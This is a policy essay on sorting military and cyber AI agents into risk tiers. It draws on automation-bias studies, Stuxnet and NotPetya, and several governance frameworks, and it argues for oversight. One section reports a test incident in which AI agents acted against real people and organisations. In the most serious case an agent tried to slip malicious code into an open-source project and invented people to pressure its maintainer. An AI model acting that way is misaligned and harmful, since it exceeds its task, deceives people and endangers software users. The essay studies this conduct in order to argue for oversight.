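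Reports differ on the part AI played. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site. It also reports that the retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people, and heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot like Claude apparently had no decisive role in choosing the target. These accounts may all be true, since Maven could have recommended a target that people had entered in a database years earlier.

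The Pentagon had not published its findings by October 23, and Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the department planned to withhold them until after the November elections. Egypt Independent reported that an intelligence review that normally follows soon after such a strike had not begun by early July.

If a person did approve the strike, the approval did not prevent this mistake. As Semafor points out, reviewers who had outdated information and did not compare new satellite photos with old ones had little reason to doubt the target. More time would not have helped them if they had spent it rereading the same record. A comparison with a recent image might have saved the school, and an independent check of that kind should count toward a lower tier.

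凤凰网 reports that investigators found over-reliance on AI, and that some Central Command personnel had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in it, so each side could have believed that the other was checking for outdated records.

### How often people catch a machine's mistakes

Experiments on automation bias suggest that such misplaced trust is common. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task and gave some of the students a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who faced the same events without it.

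Professionals can also be misled by wrong suggestions from an automated system. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

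Neither experiment involved targeting, and military reviewers may do better or worse. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 targets and 10 are wrong. Reviewers who performed like the most experienced radiologists would catch four or five of the 10, and reviewers who performed like the least experienced would catch two. Such review is useful, but it catches far too few errors to justify treating the agent as if it could not cause a wrongful strike.

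Officials can test how well a particular check catches errors. Airport security agencies project images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them, and a command could similarly insert known errors into a practice queue of targets. The exercise would have to run at the pace the commander expects in war, because a team that catches 19 out of 20 errors at five targets an hour may catch far fewer at 42 targets an hour.

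## Cyber tools whose effects are hard to bound

With some cyber tools, nobody knows beforehand even roughly what they can destroy, so an official estimating a deployment's worst credible consequence has to guess at the most important number. A reviewer who approves a bad target for a strike at least knows roughly what the strike can destroy, because the warhead has a known size.

### Four questions about an effect

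An effect is bounded if planners can say before acting which targets it will affect, how far it will spread, how long it will last, and whether anyone can undo it. A bounded effect can still be terrible. A bomb kills people and nobody can reverse that, but planners can state all of this in advance.

| Question | Bomb | Intrusion that does not spread | Self-spreading program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which targets? | Whatever is at the aim point | The machines the operator has entered | Any machine that meets the program's conditions |
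| How far? | Blast, fragments and perhaps fire | Whatever depends on those machines | Wherever it can reach vulnerable machines |
| How long? | Moments, apart from fires and duds | Until the operator withdraws or the owner repairs the damage | Until it runs out of machines or reaches a stop date |
| Can anyone undo it? | No | Sometimes, if backups exist | Rarely, because nobody knows where all the copies are |

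The think tank CFR draws a similar contrast between a strategic bomber, which delivers measurable effects against nearly interchangeable targets, and cyber weapons, which lack that "universal lethality." It concludes that cyber operations tend to be self-limiting, because an attacker needs long preparation for each target and a victim who wants to retaliate may not have the right tool or access. This is a good argument about intrusions built for one network, but it is much less reassuring about programs that copy themselves, which need no separate preparation for each victim.

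### Stuxnet and NotPetya

Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, was a self-spreading program aimed at the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. According to Common Dreams (2013), American reports citing senior intelligence sources attributed it to the United States and Israel. The program changed the centrifuges' speed while showing their operators normal readings. Outside analysts estimated that it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a tenth of those at the Natanz plant.

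Stuxnet's designers tried to limit both its damage and its spread. The destructive part ran only on a computer connected to certain industrial controllers in a specific arrangement. A copy on a USB stick would normally infect three machines and then delete itself, and the program had a stop date in June 2012. Even so, by late September 2010 the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers in more than 155 countries, about 40% of them outside Iran. Stuxnet did no deliberate damage to nearly all of these machines, but their owners still had to find and remove it, and nobody has published a reliable estimate of what that cost.

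So the designers limited the damage fairly well but the spread poorly. An evaluator has to examine damage and spread separately, because only a few conditions in the code protected the other machines, and a mistake in them would have made the same spread far more harmful.

NotPetya had no comparable check. In June 2017, attackers hid it in an update to accounting software that many Ukrainian companies used to file taxes. The American and British governments identified the attackers as the Russian military. NotPetya then spread through company networks by itself, using stolen passwords and an attack method leaked from the US National Security Agency. It scrambled the data on the machines it reached, and their owners had no working way to recover it, even if they paid the ransom.

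NotPetya was evidently aimed at Ukraine, but it could spread from any company's office there to the company's networks in other countries. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers and put its losses at up to $300 million. The drug maker Merck lost about $870 million and a European subsidiary of FedEx about $400 million. The program also reached the Russian state oil company Rosneft. The White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion, which is a rough figure. It isn't known whether the attackers expected damage on that scale.

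### Why averages mislead

Suppose a command uses a cyber tool 1,000 times. In 999 cases the unintended damage costs $10,000, and once the tool spreads and does $10 billion of damage. The average is

(999 × $10,000 + $10,000,000,000) ÷ 1,000 ≈ $10 million.

If 999 of every 1,000 uses cost about $10,000 each and the other causes a $10 billion disaster, the average cost is about $10 million per use, which is far from the cost of any single use. Almost all of that average comes from the disaster. If the disaster cost $50 billion instead, the average would rise to about $50 million, but operators would see no difference in ordinary use.

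Testing would probably miss the problem. If each use has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, there is a 61% chance that 500 trials will produce none. In that case, the evaluators would report an average cost of $10,000 and could not distinguish this tool from one with a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster.

Average damage is far more useful when a tool's damage is bounded. If the worst case cost only $1 million, the average over the same 1,000 uses would be about $11,000, and an evaluator who never saw the worst case would be off by only about 10%. A credible upper limit on the damage is therefore more useful to an official than a long record of successful use, particularly when weighing the cost of certification against the loss it might prevent.

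### Who has to approve an attack

American policy has used the severity of a cyber operation's likely consequences to decide who must approve it. President Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20 in 2012, and it remained secret until Edward Snowden leaked it in 2013 (Brookings, 2018). The directive, the White House's *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, required the President's specific approval for any operation "reasonably likely to result in 'significant consequences.'" These were loss of life, significant damage to property, significant responsive actions against the United States, serious harm to its foreign policy, or a serious economic impact on it.

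This list suits cyber tools better than the Pentagon's accident categories do, because it covers retaliation and diplomatic damage as well as deaths and repair bills. The directive also warned that even subtle operations could affect places other than the intended target. For emergency actions, which an agency head could order without waiting for the President, it required limits on "magnitude, scope, and duration," which comes close to requiring a bounded effect.

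However, "reasonably likely" is a test of probability. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 billion disaster is hardly "reasonably likely," so the tool in the example above might never have reached the President. The head of the agency that wanted to run the operation also decided whether it met this test. An agency that knew little about how a tool might spread could honestly conclude that serious consequences were unlikely.

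President Trump rescinded the directive in 2018. CyberScoop reported that critics blamed its interagency process for needless delay, while supporters valued it as a way to account for all the possible repercussions of an attack. The replacement, National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, is classified. PubKGroup's *Biden Administration Reconsidering “Unprecedented” Authorities for Military Cyber Operations* describes it as letting the Department of Defense and US Cyber Command start operations without first getting White House approval. A White House official quoted in WorkScoop's *PPD-20 successor has yielded ‘operational success,’ Federal CISO says* called the new process much quicker and credited it with "operational success." The gain in speed is easy to observe, but a few good years are weak evidence that the military lost nothing by the change, because any disaster the older process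 might have prevented would be rare.

The Biden administration reviewed the memorandum, and Briefly's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* reported that the second Trump administration planned to re-examine it. It is unclear whether the approval levels have changed since.

A newer threshold is public, though it does not govern the military. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), an August memorandum, lets vetted private companies attack foreign criminal groups' systems under government direction. According to the law firm Wiley's *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime*, the memorandum's review process resembles the 2018 one in many respects. Two program directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, must approve each operation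 in writing, and they may not approve one that would have "Critical Outcomes."

| Policy | Applies to | What the ordinary approver may not approve |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 20 (2012–2018) | Government cyber operations generally | Operations reasonably likely to cause deaths, retaliation, significant property damage, or serious diplomatic or economic harm |
| Memorandum 13 (2018) | Military cyber operations | Classified |
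| August 2026 memorandum | Companies working against foreign criminals | Operations likely to cause death or serious injury, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack |

The 2026 list leaves out economic and diplomatic harm. An operation that wiped thousands of companies' computers without hurting anyone would be covered only if lawyers considered the result a use of force. The memorandum requires a company to stop and report at once if an operation exceeds its approved limits, for example by reaching a computer in the United States. Stopping can limit the harm when an operator controls each step, but it would have done little against NotPetya, whose copies spread without further commands. The government may also require each company to post a bond of at least $1 million, a ten-thousandth of the damage attributed to NotPetya.

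None of these public texts treats an unbounded effect as a reason by itself for higher approval. A simple added rule would require approval from the next level up whenever an operation's planners cannot answer the four questions, even if they think serious harm is unlikely.

### An agent that left its exercise

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI agents could attack simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. The institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

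In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer. A human reviewer refused the code. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but it concluded that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

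The agents were allowed to use the internet, so they did not break out of anything. Anyone who had classified this deployment by its assigned task would have called it an exercise on a simulated network with no outside targets. If the maintainer had accepted the code, it could have reached everyone who installed the project, and removing it from the project would not have removed it from their computers. The institute had not given the agent a self-spreading weapon, but the agent found a way to spread code through other people's downloads.

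The behavior began on July 25, and the security team noticed it on July 28 through general monitoring of network traffic. The team then stopped every run within about an hour. The relevant figure for the duration question is therefore three days, because an operator can't stop behavior before someone notices it.

The runs also influenced one another. One agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. An analyst who multiplied the failure rates of several agents as if they were independent would greatly underestimate the chance that all of them fail.

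The institute cautions against extending these results too far, because some of the instructions contained errors that led agents to believe there was no legitimate solution, and nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. But some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. The institute also could not be certain when an agent understood that it was acting in the real world. This matters because an agent that believes it is in a simulation has little reason to follow a rule about real systems. Anthropic found a related problem in its own testing incidents, where its models tended to dismiss or misread evidence that they were on the real internet.

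The missing misuse filters matter less here than they would for a public chatbot, because a military agent meant for attacking networks would presumably also need them off. Otherwise they would block its work.

### A network that experts had hardened

In December 2026 the institute published results from a different kind of test, which measured whether models could break into a network instead of whether they stayed within limits. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its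 fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50.

The network was easier to attack than a well-run military one would be. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), no human or AI team responded to the attack, some Windows protections were disabled, and the goal was narrow. The network was also small and had no cloud services. An error in the router's setup gave the models a better starting position than the institute intended by letting them pass off outside connections as internal ones.

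That last caveat makes the result a weaker measure of the models' skill, but it strengthens the case for caution about barriers. A security company had helped build the network over five months, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had helped review its security design, yet they still left an error in the router, which is where a barrier has to work. A certifier who relied on a similar review would have missed the error too.

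The test also shows how a model upgrade can change a deployment's tier. An analyst could have argued from the test runs with GPT-5.6 Sol that control of this network's inner systems was not a credible outcome. That outcome became close to certain when its successor was given the same access. Officials would miss this change if they approved an agent's network access once and then let the vendor replace the model.

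### The Army's defensive agents

The US Army is already putting agents on its networks. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) describes Task Force Lexington, which Army Cyber Command set up in April 2026. The task force trains agents in a sandbox, has people check their work and then lets them onto the Army's part of the Pentagon network. It has also mapped out a full cyber protection team of agents. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said in October that none of the agents had yet strayed, and that the command planned to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time."

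A clean record over a few months is reassuring about frequent, minor faults but much less informative about rare ones, which may not appear in that time, just as they may not appear in 500 trials. Each time the command removes a guardrail, it may also be giving the agent a new permission, and if so, officials should classify the deployment again.

Project Griffin goes further toward automatic action. *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the Army wants agents to read data from its network sensors and carry out defensive measures themselves. They would act through existing security products, such as Microsoft Defender antivirus, and administrators would set confidence thresholds for different levels of response. The Army also asked for a complete record of every action, an "undo" function and a switch that stops pending higher-level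 actions within seconds. More than 100 companies and teams applied, and by mid-October the Army had narrowed them to two.

There is a good case for putting such agents in a lower tier. They work on the Army's own network, with its consent, and Directive 20's rules for cyber operations did not cover that kind of defense. Attackers are also getting faster. Britain's cyber agency reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, with attackers exploiting familiar weaknesses with greater speed and persistence (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). If an officer must approve every defensive step, the intruder may finish first, and the harm from that delay also counts. In Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), a senior official at the same agency warns that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers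 can.

Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who commands the Pentagon's cyber defense, has given the best reason for hesitation. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* that Stanton described an infantry soldier under fire whose radio depends on the network. If an agent changes a setting that nobody understands, it could cut the soldier off. An undo function would restore the setting, but it would not help a soldier who had already failed to reach a medic or call off a misdirected strike. The fourth question is about reversing these consequences, not just the command that caused them.

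An adversary could also turn the agents against the network they protect. An Army official acknowledged that vulnerable agents would leave the Army more exposed than before. Without taking over an agent, an intruder who learned which signs lead it to disconnect a computer could imitate those signs on the computers the Army needs most.

The commands an agent can issue are therefore a better basis for choosing its tier than the word "defensive". Disconnecting one office laptop for an hour affects a known machine, spreads to nothing else and is easy to reverse, so an agent that can do only this could safely act alone after ordinary testing. Changing a router that serves a deployed unit does not meet all three conditions. An agent that can do this should probably need approval from someone who knows what the unit is doing, or be restricted to changes the unit has accepted beforehand.

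The damage also depends on how many commands the agent can issue before someone stops it. Suppose an agent wrongly disconnects 20 machines a second, an officer takes 30 seconds to notice, and the kill switch takes another five. By then 700 machines are offline. A small program that the agent cannot alter, and that limits it to 50 disconnections an hour, would hold the loss to 50. It would also slow the response to a real attack on hundreds of machines, so commanders would need a way to raise the limit themselves.

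### Certify the tool, certify the enclosure, or ban self-spreading

For agents that attack other people's networks, officials have roughly three ways to bound the effects.

Evaluators could certify each cyber tool, much as the Air Force certifies munitions, by checking how it recognizes its target, whether it copies itself, when it stops and what it leaves behind. An agent could then choose among approved tools but not change them. This would suit a fixed program with a single purpose, but capable agents make their own tools. When the models attacked the institute's hardened network, they built or repaired tools as they went, and this improvisation is much of what makes them useful. A command that limited its agents to certified tools would lose most of this improvisation. If it allowed other tools, the agents might never run the certified ones. Evaluators would also have to predict how a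 tool behaves on a foreign network they have never seen.

Certifying the enclosure means examining the barriers around the agent, such as one-way links, separate networks and limits on outgoing connections. Inspectors need not predict the agent's behavior, and this approach would have prevented the July incident, in which the agents used an open connection. The router error shows that reviewers can miss a flaw, but that error was in a whole company network with many services, and a single one-way link is far easier to check. The more serious objection is that an attacking agent has to leave its enclosure to do its job, and the barriers at home do not limit what it does inside an adversary's network. Certifying the enclosure is therefore a strong remedy for training, testing and most defensive work, but a weak one for attack.

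A third option is to bar agents from using self-spreading tools and leave such tools to people. The rule is short and addresses the property that made NotPetya so expensive. The military would lose some capability, since Stuxnet probably got into a plant with no internet connection by copying itself. The strongest objection is that banning a category of software would not stop an agent from doing the spreading itself. An agent that breaks into one machine, finds a password there, uses it to enter the next and installs a helper program has behaved like a self-spreading program, even if none of its tools can copy themselves.

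The ban would also have to limit the agent's reach. For instance, the relay that carries an agent's commands could refuse to connect to any machine not on a list that a person had approved, and the ban could forbid the agent to leave behind anything that runs without the relay. The first two questions would then have answers again, for as long as the relay worked and the listed machines could not pass commands on. These limits would also make the agent slower and more dependent on a connection that the adversary may cut. If the agent cannot carry out its mission within those limits, planners cannot state where the effects will end, and officials should classify the agent as one that can spread.

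## Proposals for sorting AI agents into tiers

The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) put some software that could spread by itself into a special category. The Biden administration issued the framework with National Security Memorandum 25, and the category was part of American policy from October 2024 until June 2026. Other governments, companies and researchers have their own schemes for sorting AI systems. The schemes differ in what they sort, which criteria they use, what they require of the top tier, and who decides where a system belongs.

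### The 2024 framework

The framework applied to AI in "national security systems," a legal term for the government systems used in intelligence, military command and weapons. It sorted uses of AI, so one model could fall into different categories in different jobs. A use could be prohibited, high-impact or neither. (A separate category covered decisions about federal employees, such as hiring.)

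Some of the framework's prohibitions were absolute, such as the ban on using AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. Others allowed a use under certain conditions. For example, agencies could use AI to estimate the civilian casualties of a planned strike only after rigorous testing, and only if trained people oversaw the estimates and were responsible for them. The framework also prohibited removing the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

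Under the framework, a use was high-impact if the AI's output served as "a principal basis" for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, safety or civil rights, among other things. The framework presumed that certain uses met this test. One was operating malicious software designed to let AI spread or damage critical infrastructure without human oversight. Another was identifying people in real time for military action from biometric data alone. An agent that released a program like NotPetya would therefore have had the same minimum requirements as a face-recognition camera at a checkpoint.

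Those requirements were sensible but fairly light. An agency had to weigh the benefits against the risks, test the system in a realistic setting, train its operators, guard against automation bias and keep monitoring the system in use. "To the extent practicable," someone not directly involved in developing the system had to evaluate it, but that person could be the agency's own chief AI officer. The same officer could waive any minimum practice for up to a year at a time, for instance if it would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations," but had to report each waiver to the president's national security adviser within three days.

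Each agency decided for itself which of its uses were high-impact and sent the adviser a list every year. The framework exempted AI in "controlled testing conditions" when an agency ran the required tests. That exemption has looked riskier since July 2026, when agents in the UK AI Security Institute's tests acted against real people and organizations.

### The repeal and the missing replacement

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which rescinded National Security Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance," including the framework. NSPM-11 keeps a few prohibitions, such as one on unlawful surveillance, but has no tiers or list of high-impact uses.

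Commentators disagree about how much the new memorandum changed. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a pair of commentaries by Nguyen and Horowitz, the former defense official Michael Horowitz finds "more continuity than change" in the policy, because both memorandums keep human commanders responsible for what AI does. The privacy group EPIC objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new memorandum provides no comparable framework. Horowitz may be right about the principles, but EPIC is right that the framework for sorting uses was not replaced, and officials no longer have a public, government-wide list of dangerous military uses to consult.

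NSPM-11 ordered a replacement of sorts, a policy for governing AI in national security systems. The Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office had 90 days, until September 3, to issue it. They do not appear to have published it, but it may exist, since the memorandum also called for a classified annex by the same date. The department and the intelligence agencies had until October 3 to submit standard testing methods, including methods for "high-security AI systems." The memorandum does not define that term, which is the closest it comes to suggesting a stricter class.

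### Civilian agencies and the British military

The new policy may resemble the rules for civilian agencies, because NSPM-11 calls for as much consistency with them as is appropriate. Those rules are in the budget office's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025, which replaced several risk levels with a single "high-impact" category, according to ML Strategies' *OMB Issues New Guidance* (2025). The category covers AI whose output is the basis for decisions about civil rights, health and safety, or access to things like housing, credit and jobs. Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order* adds that AI for diagnosing patients is presumed to be high-impact.

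High-impact systems need testing before use and other minimum practices, and an agency must stop using any that do not comply. The agency's chief AI officer can again waive requirements, but agencies must make these waivers public, according to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, by the law firm Wiley.

A single category is easy to administer and may be enough for civilian agencies. A military version would put a strike-planning agent in the same class as software that screens job applicants. Officials could then treat the strike planner more strictly only case by case, or by making the rules for job screening stricter too.

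Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a ministry-wide directive known as JSP 936, an ethical risk assessment determines the level of approval a system needs, according to Burges Salmon's *Implementing Dependable AI in Defence*. Responsible AI Senior Officers oversee the process, and UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI* reports that every major organization in the ministry has appointed one.

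This arrangement makes better use of senior people's time than a single category does, because they see only the riskier systems. However, each officer works for the organization whose systems they oversee. Approval from someone more senior also adds little if that person has only the developer's evidence to go on. MIL-STD-882E has the same weakness when it refers high risks to a senior official.

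### Limiting what an agent may do

Researchers have proposed finer scales. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe one that the oil company ExxonMobil developed for its own agents. It has five "allowed autonomy levels":

| Level | What the agent may do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Perform one small task when a person calls on it | Carry out the work themselves |
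| A2 | Give advice | Make every decision and take every action |
| A3 | Carry out a series of steps that people approve, or can reverse or mitigate | Supervise |
| A4 | Pursue a goal without approval for each step, even if some steps are irreversible | Set goals and limits |
| A5 | Run operations within a policy | Set the policy |

Reviewers first rate what the system is technically able to do, from C1 to C5, and this rating sets the highest level it could have. If the risk at that level is unacceptable, they consider a lower one. If even the lowest level, A1, is too risky, the developers have to redesign the system.

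An ExxonMobil agent helps engineers review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It is capable enough for A3, but the company holds it at A2 because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well. Another system finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could work at A4 but stays at A3 because an unsupervised repair might corrupt other data. Zheng and colleagues rate each system as a whole, not part by part. This is the right approach for military agents too, because their permissions can combine.

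The scale is useful for deciding how much freedom to give an agent, but a level covers only what the agent is allowed to do. If the oil-field agent had a password that let it change pump settings, it would still be rated A2. ExxonMobil does add technical controls to the data system, including fixed limits on how many times an agent can repeat a step.

A Brazilian proposal sets limits according to an agent's place in the military. Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026), in *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, distinguish four types of employment:

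- **Administrative:** The agent can freely search and combine non-sensitive data, such as maintenance records, but it only writes reports.
- **Strategic:** It can see high-level intelligence and plans and produce analyses. Generals and the defense ministry make the decisions.
- **Operational:** It can see command data for a whole theater and propose courses of action, which the operational commander must approve.
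- **Tactical:** It can read a unit's sensors in real time, but only to give alerts and suggestions. People directly control anything that affects a weapon.

An advantage of these rules is that a commander could apply them without learning anything about AI. But the level of command is a poor guide to possible harm. An agent that drafts aircraft repair orders would count as administrative, even though a missed inspection could cause a crash. A strategic agent that misread an adversary's intentions might do more damage than any tactical one.

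Braga and colleagues also suggest measuring how long people take to approve a recommendation and how often they override one. These figures would help officials decide how much weight to give an approval.

### Combining criteria and keeping them current

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) uses several criteria together to sort AI systems into three tiers: learning, exploration and frontier AI. The tier determines who may have access to a system. A small teaching model that anyone can download belongs in Tier 1. Tier 3 is for vetted organizations, which must accept identity checks, full records of use and the possibility of losing access.

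A system gets a score from 1 to 3 for its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of errors in its field, and its declared use and safety record. The highest score sets the tier:

*T* = max{*T*_C, *T*_A, *T*_D, *T*_S}.

If a military agent scores 2 for capability, 1 for autonomy, 3 for consequences and 3 for declared use, its average is 2.25, which would round down to Tier 2, but its maximum score puts it in Tier 3. Using the maximum keeps a developer from offsetting a dangerous use with a less capable model. Another good rule is that a system may go up a tier until its developer shows that it is safe.

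The scheme doesn't distinguish between military agents. Any system offered for operational use in defense goes into Tier 3, so an agent that sorts a supply office's email would be in the same tier as one that plans missile strikes. Toh and Jain wrote the scheme to control the spread of powerful models, and the difference may not matter for that purpose.

The other schemes sort a system and then leave it in place until someone reviews it. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes to adjust an agent's authority as the evidence changes. The person or organization responsible for the agent sets a ceiling. Below that ceiling, control software works out how much authority the current evidence justifies. A piece of evidence *e* counts at time *t* only if

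Valid(*e*, *t*) and Applicable(*e*, *X*ₜ),

where *X*ₜ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. A test result can remain valid, in that nobody has found a mistake in it, and still not apply to today's conditions.

Shajari's example is a trading agent tested in calm markets. When prices swing violently, those tests no longer show how the agent will behave. The software can then lower the agent's trading limits, require a person to approve each trade or allow the agent only to make recommendations. If conditions calm down, the software can restore the agent's authority. Each change gives the authority a new version number. If an order approved under version 41 is still queued when version 42 takes effect, it is rejected and needs new approval.

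This would suit a battlefield, where an enemy may change tactics overnight. But the evidence is thin, because Shajari tested it only on trading scenarios with a simulated broker. It also works only if the control software receives information about the change. Software that relied on the main intelligence database would have missed the changes at the Minab school.

### One strike agent under seven schemes

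Suppose an agent at a theater headquarters reads intelligence, proposes targets, chooses a unit to strike each one and drafts the order, with an estimate of civilian casualties. An officer must sign every order, and the system that transmits orders rejects unsigned ones.

| Scheme | What it sorts | Where the strike agent lands | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 framework (repealed) | Uses of AI | Probably high-impact; prohibited if testing or oversight of the casualty estimates is inadequate | The agency |
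| M-25-21 | Uses of AI in civilian systems | Outside its scope; high-impact if a military policy copied the definition | The agency |
| JSP 936 | AI systems, by ethical risk | Presumably a senior level of approval | The defense organization |
| Zheng and colleagues | Whole agent systems in their settings | A2 if a person sends the signed order, A3 if the agent does | The organization's risk reviewers |
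| Braga and colleagues | Types of military employment | Operational; the commander must approve | The armed forces |
| Toh and Jain | AI systems, by their highest score | Tier 3 | An independent body |
| Shajari | An agent's current authority | Between recommending targets and drafting orders, depending on the evidence | Control software, under a human ceiling |

The 2024 framework left AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to Directive 3000.09, so the requirements for the strike agent could have depended on how lawyers classified it. If they had treated it as part of a weapon system, the directive would have exempted it from senior review as semi-autonomous, but the framework's high-impact rules would probably have applied if they had treated it as planning software.

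Suppose the headquarters goes from five strikes a day with small rockets to 1,000 a day with large missiles. The possible harm is hundreds of times greater, but the agent would keep the same place under the 2024 framework, M-25-21, the ExxonMobil scale, the Brazilian proposal and the three access tiers, unless someone decided that the officer's signature no longer counted as approval. A British risk assessment might reflect the difference, and control software could cap the number of strikes, but only if someone had written that cap into its rules. None of the seven schemes sets the number of deaths, or the size of loss, that should move an agent to a higher tier.

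### How the top tiers compare with nuclear surety

None of these schemes has a tier comparable to nuclear surety. The 2024 framework was the broadest, since it required an evaluation, trained operators and continued monitoring. But its standard of independence was far looser than the Air Force's for nuclear software. The framework also had no reliability screening or two-person rule, and an official could waive its minimum practices year after year.

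Toh and Jain would give an independent body the power to assign tiers, which is a stronger measure than any in the government schemes. But their top tier mostly restricts who can use a system, so a carefully vetted command with complete records could still operate an agent that picks the wrong targets. Systems at the upper levels of the ExxonMobil scale need "significantly stronger justification and safeguards," but Zheng and colleagues let each organization decide what those are.

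The 2024 framework had no category between ordinary risk management and prohibition for agents that could do catastrophic harm but are too useful to ban. A revised framework could keep the high-impact category, with its modest requirements, and add a much smaller class above it that would require surety-grade certification.

### How a program office could under-classify its own system

Suppose the office developing the strike agent wants it in service by spring. It could get a lower classification without lying.

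The office might write that the officer's judgment is the principal basis for each strike and that the agent only informs it. Under the 2024 wording, that description would have removed the agent from the high-impact category, although the condition on casualty estimates would still have applied. The same description on the form might be accurate on a day with five strikes but badly wrong on a day with 500.

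The office could also choose the more convenient legal label, since the definitions that Just Security wants tightened are open to interpretation. It could also divide the agent into one program that ranks targets and another that fills in order forms, and classify each separately. The 2024 framework made this easier by covering only the functions that relied on AI, not the whole information system around them. Finally, the office could call the deployment a test and keep extending the test.

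The Pentagon's newest software rules leave much of this judgment to the organizations that want the systems. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes an instruction that took effect on September 8. Under it, the military services and other defense organizations determine the risks and necessary safeguards for each AI capability, and verify before deployment that the safeguards are sufficient. The instruction also requires a person to approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, but an office that underestimated its system's risks would probably apply that rule to too few functions.

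The case for letting offices classify their own systems is reasonable. They know the systems best, and a central board would struggle to examine every use of AI in a department with millions of people. NSPM-11 also makes commanders answerable for the AI they use, which gives them a reason to be careful. Such accountability works well for frequent mistakes but poorly for rare disasters, because the people who chose the low tier may have changed jobs years before a disaster happens.

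As a compromise, each office could propose a tier and have someone outside its chain of command confirm it in unclear cases, as the Air Force's safety center does for nuclear equipment. Outside reviewers could also recheck a random sample of lower-tier systems. If they rechecked 10%, an office that had placed five systems too low would have a 41% chance of having at least one rechecked (1 − 0.9⁵). That may be enough to make offices more careful, provided the reviewers check each agent's actual permissions as well as the paperwork.

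### What Congress has proposed

Reviewers would also need to know when a model has behaved badly elsewhere, and AI companies often learn this first. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act in October 2026. The bill would require AI companies, mainly those with Defense Department AI deals worth at least $100 million, to tell the Pentagon about such behavior.

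These companies would have to describe their security measures, list who has access to their models' weights, and disclose cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without being asked. They would have to report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours of discovering them, and serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behavior within seven days of finding that the problem was material. Each company would also have to certify at least every 90 days that its information was still accurate and complete.

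Certification under the bill is much weaker than in nuclear surety, because the company vouches for its own reports and nobody has to approve the model before use. The bill also sorts companies by contract size, so it would cover a firm with a $150 million contract for office chatbots but not a small firm that built a $2 million agent to control a missile launcher, even though that agent could do far more harm.

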